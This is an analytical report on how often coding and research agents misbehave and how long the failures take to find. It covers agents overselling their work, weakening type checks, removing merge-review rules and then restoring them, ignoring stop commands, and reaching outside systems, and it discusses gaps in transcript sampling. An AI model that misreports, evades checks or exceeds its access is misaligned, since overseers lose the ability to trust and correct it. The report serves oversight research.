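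Developers' objections differed between agents run inside a code editor and those started from the command line. In an editor, developers see each change as it appears. They often use command-line agents for larger jobs that they do not follow step by step.

| | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Share that broke an explicit constraint | 32.26% | 49.49% |
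| Share that misreported the agent's work | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Share with faulty code | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Share of damaging episodes that affected external systems | 1.60% | 7.82% |

Command-line users objected less than half as often per message. Their agents may have failed less, or the users may have seen less of what the agents did. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

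Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message declined, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes. Better agents are probably the main reason for the decline, but the count would also fall if users came to trust their agents and stopped checking. The share of broken constraints grew within both editor sessions and command-line sessions. The growth in misreporting's share is not statistically significant in either group alone, so part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions.

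### Failures that nobody objects to

This count cannot include failures that users never noticed or that they fixed by hand without telling the agent, though users who noticed a failure could still file a complaint. Unnoticed failures include silent failures, meaning misbehaviour that leaves no sign the customer is likely to notice soon. How long a silent failure stays hidden depends on what has to happen before it causes trouble.

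*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a false claim of success that could have stayed hidden for a long time. A developer wanted every table in a database to have the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches, whether the table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But if a table's key already combined several columns, the new code stopped before it reached the indexes. The user challenged the report, and a reading of the code exposed the gap. Otherwise, the database would have kept returning correct answers, but more slowly. Somebody might have complained about slow pages once the table had grown, perhaps months later, and would have had little reason to connect them with the agent.

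In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published the second transcript study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It gives another example, in which an agent weakened a check. The agent faced errors from type checking, which catches mistakes such as passing text where a program needs a number. It wrote a loop that added a line to the top of test files in two folders that made the checker skip them, and the errors disappeared. A colleague who read the changed files would have seen the added lines within minutes, but a developer who looked only at the clean result would have found nothing wrong until a later change broke something that the checker would have caught. The later change would then have appeared to be the cause.

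Project histories give a rough idea of how long such defects last. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 pairs of changes to open-source software in which the first change passed its tests but introduced a defect, and the second repaired it. The median time between the two changes was 88 days, and the longest was 1,215. In 129 pairs, the defect produced a wrong result without raising an error. The pairs do not come from agent sessions. They also exclude defects that nobody has found yet, so the real delays are probably longer. By day 88, Claude Code would by default have deleted the session's transcript, so the customer would usually have no record left to send.

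The agent itself is unlikely to report a defect it has introduced, because it mostly fails to notice them. Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the first task in each pair. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers told them about the defect, the models repaired it 91.2% of the time.

Even a fault that stops a program can last for weeks if the code rarely runs or nobody gets round to fixing it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in which GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. A maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later.

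### Reading the transcripts without waiting for users

Transluce analysed about 8,600 transcripts, some from *SWE-chat* and some from its own staff's work with coding agents. Claude Opus 5 served as the judge. For each transcript, it decided whether the agent had done either of two things:

- **Overselling:** the agent gave the user a better picture of its work than the evidence in the session supported, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it had not run them.
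- **Monitor evasion:** the agent weakened or bypassed a check on its work without the user's permission, for instance by disabling a test or skipping a required review.

A case was severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

| Share of sessions | *SWE-chat* | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| of which severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
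| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| of which severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

(The severe rows are also shares of all sessions.)

In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent told the user only that it was merging the change. It then removed both requirements, merged its own unreviewed code and restored the requirements, so the settings looked the same as before. The project's systems deployed the code automatically. The user could have discovered the missing review from the log, or from a fault in the new code.

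A user caught a severe case of overselling much sooner. An agent tried to ask the user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only empty answers. It then wrote a file of decisions the user had supposedly made, for other agents to rely on. The user noticed because they had not been asked any questions.

Transluce concentrated its error checks on the severe cases. It tested the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, revised them over several rounds and compared the results with a small human-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote a defence of the agent in every severe case before deciding whether the verdict should stand. For the milder cases, the published account gives no precision figure comparable to Tang and colleagues' 0.93, and the threshold for counting them was low. In one example from the judge's instructions, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified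 working" although the page was behind a login it could not pass. The instructions count this as overselling but describe the verdict as borderline.

The judge could also miss problems. It had to check the whole transcript to confirm that an agent hadn't disclosed a skipped step, which Transluce found harder than spotting a false statement. It could find monitor evasion only where there was a check to evade. One user, whose sessions contained explicit review rules, accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. Another user's agent might take just as many shortcuts without breaking any rule the judge could find.

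### How much do users miss?

About 3,640 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected involved misreporting. Even if each had come from a different session, users would have objected to a misreport in fewer than 18% of sessions. Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the sessions from *SWE-chat*. At face value, these figures mean that users objected in at most about half of the affected sessions.

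Yang and colleagues used a different method, and their result supports the higher figure. They drew 435 work reports from the same collection, one per session, and compared the claims in each with the agent's records by hand. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They checked only one report per session, though a session can contain several, so they were probably stricter than Transluce's judge.

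The figures of 18% and more than a third differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Users may notice a small exaggeration and let it pass, and Tang and colleagues included editor sessions, which the other two studies did not take from *SWE-chat*. Neither Transluce nor Yang and colleagues counted how often users had objected to the claims they flagged, so the share that users miss is unknown. Users probably miss a large share of misreporting, but the studies give almost no basis for estimating how much severe damage they miss.

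Misreporting is also the failure most likely to hide the others. When Yang and colleagues sorted 339 misreports that agents had admitted after a challenge, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of these agents had not invented their work. One merged a contributor's changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place, so the contributor's proposal still showed conflicts. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check belonged to the previous version. In both cases a user who asked for evidence would have seen real successes. (The Replit agent's false statement that data was beyond recovery was unusual in making matters look worse.)

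Correcting a misreport took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. A misreport does little harm once the user has noticed it, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that most episodes resulted only in wasted effort or lost trust. The more harmful cases are more likely to be those in which the user believed the report and built on it.

An experiment with a known right answer does not depend on what users notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by having them review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4%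 of those runs, they falsely claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Someone who requests an audit to avoid reading the files is unlikely to discover that the agent skipped some until a missed defect causes harm. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which are newer than those in the public transcripts, so the problem did not end with the models of early 2026.

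*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code. Neither passing tests nor review by a language model was enough to detect them.

Studies of code that projects have accepted are more reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no association between agents' help and a higher risk of later defects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found no evidence that agents' code needs more defect fixes. On weakened tests, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 accepted changes in 391 Java projects. Changes made with an agent's help deleted tests less often than other changes did, and when they modified tests, they added checks more often.

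These results are evidence against the idea that agents are filling projects with hidden faults at an unusual rate. But they cover only changes that somebody accepted, and they count only defects that somebody has found. We can also learn little from them about deleted data, because an agent can empty a database table without changing any code.

### Public projects and closed company systems

All the sessions in Tang and colleagues' study came from people who let strangers read their logs. Such people tend to be early adopters, and the collection underrepresents private projects and companies' internal use. In Transluce's own sessions, the only private ones in either study, overselling was about a sixth as common as in the public sessions, and monitor evasion about a twentieth as common. Staff at a lab that studies agents may give clearer instructions, use other models or set fewer formal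 checks for an agent to evade. Because the rates differed so much at this one organisation, the public rates can't be assumed to hold at a bank or a car rental company.

Many companies have reviewers, separate test systems and monitoring that a hobby project lacks, and these would catch some failures before a user had to. But companies also run agents in automated pipelines where no person reads the conversation, and Tang and colleagues' method would find no episodes there, however badly the agent behaved. Both studies cover only coding, so they have no examples of an agent that changes orders or closes support tickets.

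The public collections probably also undercount the worst failures. *SWE-chat* receives a session when the developer publishes the work, and Yang and colleagues note that abandoned work may leave no log. SpecStory saves its histories inside the project's folder, so an agent that empties the folder can destroy the record too. The 11 severe episodes therefore cannot show how often failures like the PocketOS deletion happen.

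A company could measure its own rate of false claims, because it has the transcripts. Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. On the public reports, it found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. They have not tested it on company systems. If a company ran such a program before anyone read the report, it could learn of many false claims of success within minutes, without sending a conversation to the agent's maker.

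It would probably not have helped the online shop, because the agent's report would have matched the transcript unless something in the session showed that the database was live.

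## Searching public records for agent failures

Makers rarely see their customers' transcripts, but some customers post screenshots of them. Journalists, security researchers and the developers themselves publicly describe other failures. In 2026, three groups compiled lists of such reports. A list could shorten the detection window if a maker learned of a failure from it before the customer complained, or used it to see that several complaints had the same cause.

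### 3.4 million posts on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for signs of scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. The study also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be disobedient without being covert, so much of what the search found is misbehaviour of the kind that Lemkin and Crane complained about. The researchers chose X partly because Lemkin's case had first become public there.

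The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps:

1. Software collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour ("delete", "bypass") or alarm ("yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. There were 3,391,950 of these.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, under instructions to keep doubtful ones. It kept 183,420.
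3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that an ordinary mistake did not explain at least as well. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper were posts with an image or link that a quick screening had not ruled out. Fewer than one in 200 passed the scoring.

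To test the scoring, two experts and nine models rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, the highest of the nine models. The test was small, and the researchers used the same posts to choose the model and to evaluate it. The incident count also depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5.

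### One incident, from post to classification

The incident that people posted about most involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025. An OpenClaw agent with access to Summer Yue's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages and kept going while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

A post about this would easily pass the first step, since "openclaw" and "delete" are both search terms and a screenshot of the conversation counts as an image. It would also pass the screening, because the model checked for AI acting against a user's intentions. Opus 4.6 then judged whether the agent had simply misunderstood. That would be plausible after one vague instruction, but it is much less likely when the agent ignored several commands to stop. The incident must have scored between 5 and 7, because the only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer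 who had rejected its code.

The 895 posts included 112 about Yue's email, spread over 17 days. Software grouped these by wording, product and type of action, and a further check confirmed that they described one event. Without this step, that event would have made up an eighth of the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues classify it as misalignment rather than scheming, presumably because the agent hid nothing and later admitted that it had disobeyed.

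OpenClaw's developers could hardly have learned anything new about this case from the search, because so many people were already discussing it. Such a search would be more useful for finding a failure that one customer mentions once.

### The same event or the same fault

Merging posts correctly was difficult. The July 2025 Replit deletion appears to be counted as two incidents, from posts of 21 October and 21 December. Both posts were in a group of five about Replit, which the final check split into five incidents. One of the five was a round-up of failures by several companies' agents, and another was a follow-up to a post already in the group. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the final check as manual, but their software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so it is unclear how much a person read.

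The software made the opposite error with six posts about agents that ran on Claude and deleted data, merging them because the product and the action matched. The check separated them again because they described six different losses, including a mobile app's folder, some user accounts and recordings of calls.

That was right for counting events, but a maker might learn more from the group as the software left it. Six customers lost data to agents running on the same company's models within ten weeks, and some of the losses could have a common cause. In the last one, which somebody posted about on 4 March, the agent deleted a Downloads folder because it had not checked for symlinks. Symlinks work much like Windows junctions, which Claude Code reportedly followed into live files six months later. It is unknown whether the two losses had the same cause or whether anyone at Anthropic saw the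 March post, but an engineer who had seen it could have tested for the problem.

### More misbehaviour or more posting?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of their search and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. To test whether this was because people were posting more about AI, they compared the rise with two other counts from X, and both grew less. Posts that passed the screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 grew from 0.2% to 0.6%.

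They also fitted a regression to the daily counts, which in simplified form is

log(expected incidents on day *d*) = *a* + *b* · *d* + *c*₁ · log(screened posts) + *c*₂ · log(negative posts)

Here *b* is the daily growth after allowing for how much people were talking about the subject. Without the last two terms, *b* was 0.013, or about 47% growth a month. With them, it was 0.008, or about 27% a month. More talk about AI therefore accounts for some of the rise, but probably less than half.

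The regression cannot separate worse behaviour from wider use. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those five months, and if twice as many people run agents that behave exactly as before, there will be about twice as many failures to post about. People may also have become more likely to attach a screenshot, perhaps after seeing posts like Yue's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but to settle the question they would need the number of sessions people ran, which only the makers have.

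Later counts are another reason for caution. The think tank has continued the search as a monthly observatory, which recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the early growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 2,000 incidents. Instead, it had slightly fewer than the last 32 days of the original study. The observatory may have changed its method since then, but a count that can nearly double in a month is weak evidence of a trend in how agents behave.

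### Why 487 records give no failure rate

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, drew on a much wider range of public reports. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press articles and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, including one for the Replit deletion. The latest is from early September 2026. Each record must have a web page that still opens and a quotation from it that supports the entry. This establishes that somebody made the claim, but not that every detail is true.

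The registry sorts its records by how they became public:

| Type of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that came out through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Responsible disclosure usually means that whoever finds a weakness tells the supplier privately before publishing it.

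Some of the 92 failures without an attacker involved machines that act in the physical world and do not run on generative AI. According to the registry's more detailed breakdown, a generative system took the harmful action in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused real harm.

The mistake caused harm in 87 of the 92 cases, more likely because harmless mistakes rarely become public than because an agent's mistakes nearly always hurt somebody. If an agent deletes a folder and its user restores it from a backup five minutes later, newspapers have nothing to report.

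Kumar and colleagues decline to infer failure rates, partly for this reason. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times people ran the agents. The registry contains only an unknown share of the failures and no information about how often people ran the agents. Even the proportion of records with real harm, 38% overall, depends on who publishes. If researchers disclosed another 199 weaknesses, again with two cases of harm, the figure would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

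Some of this dependence comes from one independent research site. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The records are also a poor basis for comparing kinds of agent. Of the same 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those about agents that needed a person's approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Approval may make agents far safer, but this gap is weak evidence of it, because 23 of the 25 records about agents with approval come from security researchers, whose findings rarely involve a victim. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the whole registry the same mix of record types, the figures became 41% and 45%, but these are also unreliable because they rest on very few cases of agents with approval.

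The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt-injection tests. An agent could pass all of them and still delete the wrong folder with no attacker involved. A company that sells agents could look through the 92 failures for situations its own tests leave out.

An engineer would have to go back to the original sources to rebuild one of those situations. The registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is blank in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard worked. The researchers' employer sells products for securing agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. This conflict could have influenced which reports they collected, though they included many failures unrelated to attacks.

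### Incidents that the developers reported themselves

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list of cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies.

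METR found 18 of the 44 cases in its own evaluations. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested a model and what it found. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies in the assessment shared the remaining two anonymously. None comes from a customer's complaint. METR believes most of the 24 published cases happened in real use, but it learned of them because a developer had decided to write about them.

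METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It found both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

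This is encouraging for a developer that watches the agents its own staff use, because it can store the transcripts and run a monitor over them. In a private deployment, the customer may have the only transcript and no monitor.

The finding also partly reflects how METR built the list. An agent that erased its traces would probably not be on it, because nobody would have known what to report. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. METR had also found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own evaluations, and it listed only those it thought most interesting. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Axios.

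METR leaves out accidents, such as when an agent destroys a live database after mistaking it for a test copy, because the agent did not knowingly overstep, however much damage it did. Acting on the wrong target in this way was the most common mistake in the real harms that Wang and colleagues collected.

### Do the lists reach a maker sooner?

| List | Sources | When an incident appears | Main blind spots |
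|---|---|---|---|
| Search of X by Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Users' posts with an image or a shared chat | At least five months after the earliest posts in the paper; four to eight weeks in the July count | Ordinary mistakes, confidential work, other websites |
| Registry by Kumar and colleagues | Advisories, researchers, press, courts, other databases | After it becomes public; up to 14 months after the event for the Replit deletion | Failures that never became public, and most harmless ones |
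| METR's list | Developers' documents, METR's own tests, two companies | After the developer publishes or shares it | Accidents, and whatever developers missed or withheld |

None of the three publications mentions a supplier that learned of a fault from its list. This may have happened without becoming public, since a company would have little reason to announce it. But it is unlikely for most entries because of how the lists are compiled. The developers themselves supplied more than half of the incidents on METR's list. With responsible disclosure, the researcher usually tells the supplier before the public. Replit learned of a failure from Lemkin's own post on X, not from a list.

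Older databases are also slow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) notes that the 109 incidents the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026 did not all happen in those months. The database's page on reporting lag defines it as the time from an incident to the first published report of it. This differs from the detection window, because a supplier may know of a failure long before the press does, or may miss an article that has been online for weeks.

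Searching X could shorten the window the most, because software can find a post within minutes. A maker could search for its own products every day instead of waiting for a monthly count. It would need different rules from those of Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who were looking for scheming and told the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. If the online shop's developer had posted about the lost orders, the post would have entered their collection only with a screenshot, and it might still have scored too low as a simple mix-up between two databases. The maker would need to hear about that mix-up, because other customers' agents could repeat it.

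A post is of little use to the agent maker's engineers unless they can ask its author for the usual details. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before showing posts to reviewers, which protects people's privacy, but their paper links to the posts it uses as examples.

A newer project tries to deliver reports directly. According to WIRED, a group of AI researchers has set up Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), a website where anyone can report harm from an AI system. Its open-source code lets others verify a problem and route the report to the company that made the model. This would help customers who do not know where to complain, as Crane might not have. But WIRED's examples are mostly chatbot problems, such as leaked personal information and delusional thinking. A report about an agent like the one at PocketOS might also have to reach the product maker and the cloud provider.

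All the public channels depend on people who are free to describe what happened. A bank's developer may see an agent delete a client's records but be forbidden to post the transcript. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect such confidentiality rules to hide many incidents from their search, so a lack of public reports from banks is no evidence that their agents behave well. The developer could still complain privately to the agent's maker. Failures that users never notice do not reach any of these channels.

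## The developers' own agents: weeks and months to discovery in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running themselves, for training, testing and internal work, did unauthorised things on other organisations' systems. Both companies took weeks or months to discover most of what had happened, even though they had the agents' transcripts and could read them without intruding on any customer's privacy.

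Comparing the developers' agents with customers' agents helps show how long failures take to discover, but not how often they occur. Several of the developers' agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some were doing cyberattack exercises.

### The breach that set off the searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face already knew of the attack, but not who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in a statement quoted by Newsday that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a company that trains the strongest models) because the agent was so sophisticated.

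The activity that led to the breach began in May, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, according to Fortune (2026). With an alert, OpenAI could have been the first to know. After the breach, OpenAI and Anthropic both searched old transcripts for similar cases.

### An Australian health portal

In June, an experimental OpenAI model used only inside the company was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. After having trouble finding the figures, it retrieved non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This website belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

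Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
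| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compares the press reports with OpenAI's statements, counts 84 days between the breach and the email, but it uses the American date for the breach (18 June) and the Australian date for the email (10 September). The delay was 83 days in either country's time. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 to tell the agency.

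The detection window ended with the first period, because OpenAI could correct its model from then on. Services Australia had to wait another month before it could start repairing its portal.

The Hugging Face breach, which gave OpenAI a reason to search, came more than three weeks into the first period. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it is not surprising that OpenAI took a few more weeks to reach one session in June. The 29 days are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

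### Where OpenAI and the government differ

Waiting for more facts did not make the first notice reliable. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, that account included credentials among the things the model retrieved. An earlier email with only the date, the website and a request to check its logs would have been more useful to the agency and would have needed less correction.

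The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the model had written data to the government's database. OpenAI mentioned a small test file in its email and files in its later post. Neither side has released the agent's logs, so outsiders can't check which account is right. Both sides agree that the model is not believed to have accessed anyone's personal records, though this rests largely on OpenAI's review.

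They also disagree about who was slow. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI, which is fair about the 83 days. But another two weeks passed between the email and the announcement (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and most of that delay was the government's. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

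In the Replit and PocketOS cases, a customer had to get the maker's attention. Here OpenAI was trying to report its own agent's failure, and it had similar trouble. Its message went to a general inbox and sat unread for a time, and several days passed before the recipient confirmed the problem. OpenAI could have avoided some of this by telephoning. Kwon conceded that it should have gone through "all the right channels".

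OpenAI also told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on the 18th and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on the 24th, the day of the prime minister's announcement. It said the activity at the institute had not met its thresholds for disclosure, because the data the agents retrieved there seemed to be public. The post does not give those thresholds, so organisations cannot tell what activity OpenAI might not tell them about.

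### Three incidents in a day, and one missed

Anthropic began its own search on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It told those organisations on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

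All three incidents happened during exercises that test how well a model can attack computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. Neither company knew this until Anthropic searched. The earliest incidents date from April, roughly three to four months before the search, which found them in about a day.

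Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains much of the delay. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is more likely to catch behaviour that recurs in many sessions than behaviour confined to one. At a hypothetical sampling rate of one transcript in twenty, each of the two incidents confined to a single run would have had a 5% chance of being sampled. The third incident took place over four runs, so the chance of sampling at least one of them would have been about 19%.

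The July search also missed a case. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the first scan had not included. One of these runs, from January, contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the miss to how the company chose what to scan. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs in which Claude might have been online, and the agent overlooked this set.

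Anthropic could therefore have reported in July that it had reviewed every run it believed relevant, and been wrong about which runs were relevant. The figure of 141,006 does not show what the search left out, however exhaustive it sounds.

### Whose sessions were among the 481 million?

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

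Anthropic says the collection contained all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations unrelated to computer security, training environments, logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a job), "and more". Every category it names could come from its own work, and customers' conversations are not on the list. "And more" could include them, but Anthropic would presumably have mentioned searching customers' traffic for break-ins, given how much customers care about who reads their data. The first scan covered only evaluation runs, which Anthropic keeps on infrastructure with no access to customer data.

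The result is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests and training. Even with 481 million transcripts, it provides no evidence either way about agents in customers' systems.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic started searching, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about old cases. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might know something about one of the murders.

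The tip ended up as spam and does not seem to have taken up detectives' time. The police apparently did not know it came from an AI system until Anthropic notified them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date of that notice as 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent. If that is right, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering the tip, and most of the delay came before the discovery.

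The dates also suggest why discovery took so long. On 9 September, before the discovery, Anthropic published the result of its search of 481 million transcripts for cases like the four break-ins. The search did not find the tip. The Philadelphia transcript may not have been in the collection. If it was, the first pass should have selected it, because a session spent visiting web pages would be full of web addresses. But Claude was supposed to be online this time and did not break into anything, so a reviewer looking for break-ins could have read the whole session without flagging it.

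Anthropic made the tip public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). By then the company was looking at a broader range of behaviour. The report has a separate category for sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should not have, and others for cases in which it worked around a restriction on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified every agency involved and described the real-world impact as minimal. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. That seems right, though a murder victim's family might disagree if detectives had followed up the tip.

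### What stored records can and cannot do

The four discoveries took very different amounts of time, even though the transcripts were available throughout.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (one organisation was hard to reach) |
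| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Probably after 18 September | 7 October |

The agents did not have to hide their actions for these delays to occur. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to do so in the four break-ins, and much of the evidence was in plain text. METR likewise concluded that routine monitoring could have caught the incidents on its own list. But nobody had set up monitoring for this kind of event, so something outside the usual routine had to prompt a search. A breach at Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to search, a competitor's announcement prompted Anthropic to, and a request for transcripts led to the discovery of the January case.

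Stored records made the late discoveries possible. If the January session had belonged to a customer whose contract required conversations to be deleted after 30 days, the transcript would have been gone by early March. Under the same contract, a session from 18 June would have been deleted before OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. A developer that relies on searching past sessions therefore has to either store them for a long time or suspect a problem early, and most customers would object to long storage.

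Searching is also expensive. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's two passes would have kept costs down by having Claude read only one transcript in fifty, but no one reads the transcripts that such a filter leaves out. A filter for public web addresses can help find a break-in on the internet, but it would have missed the online shop's agent, which deleted live orders without leaving the company's own systems.

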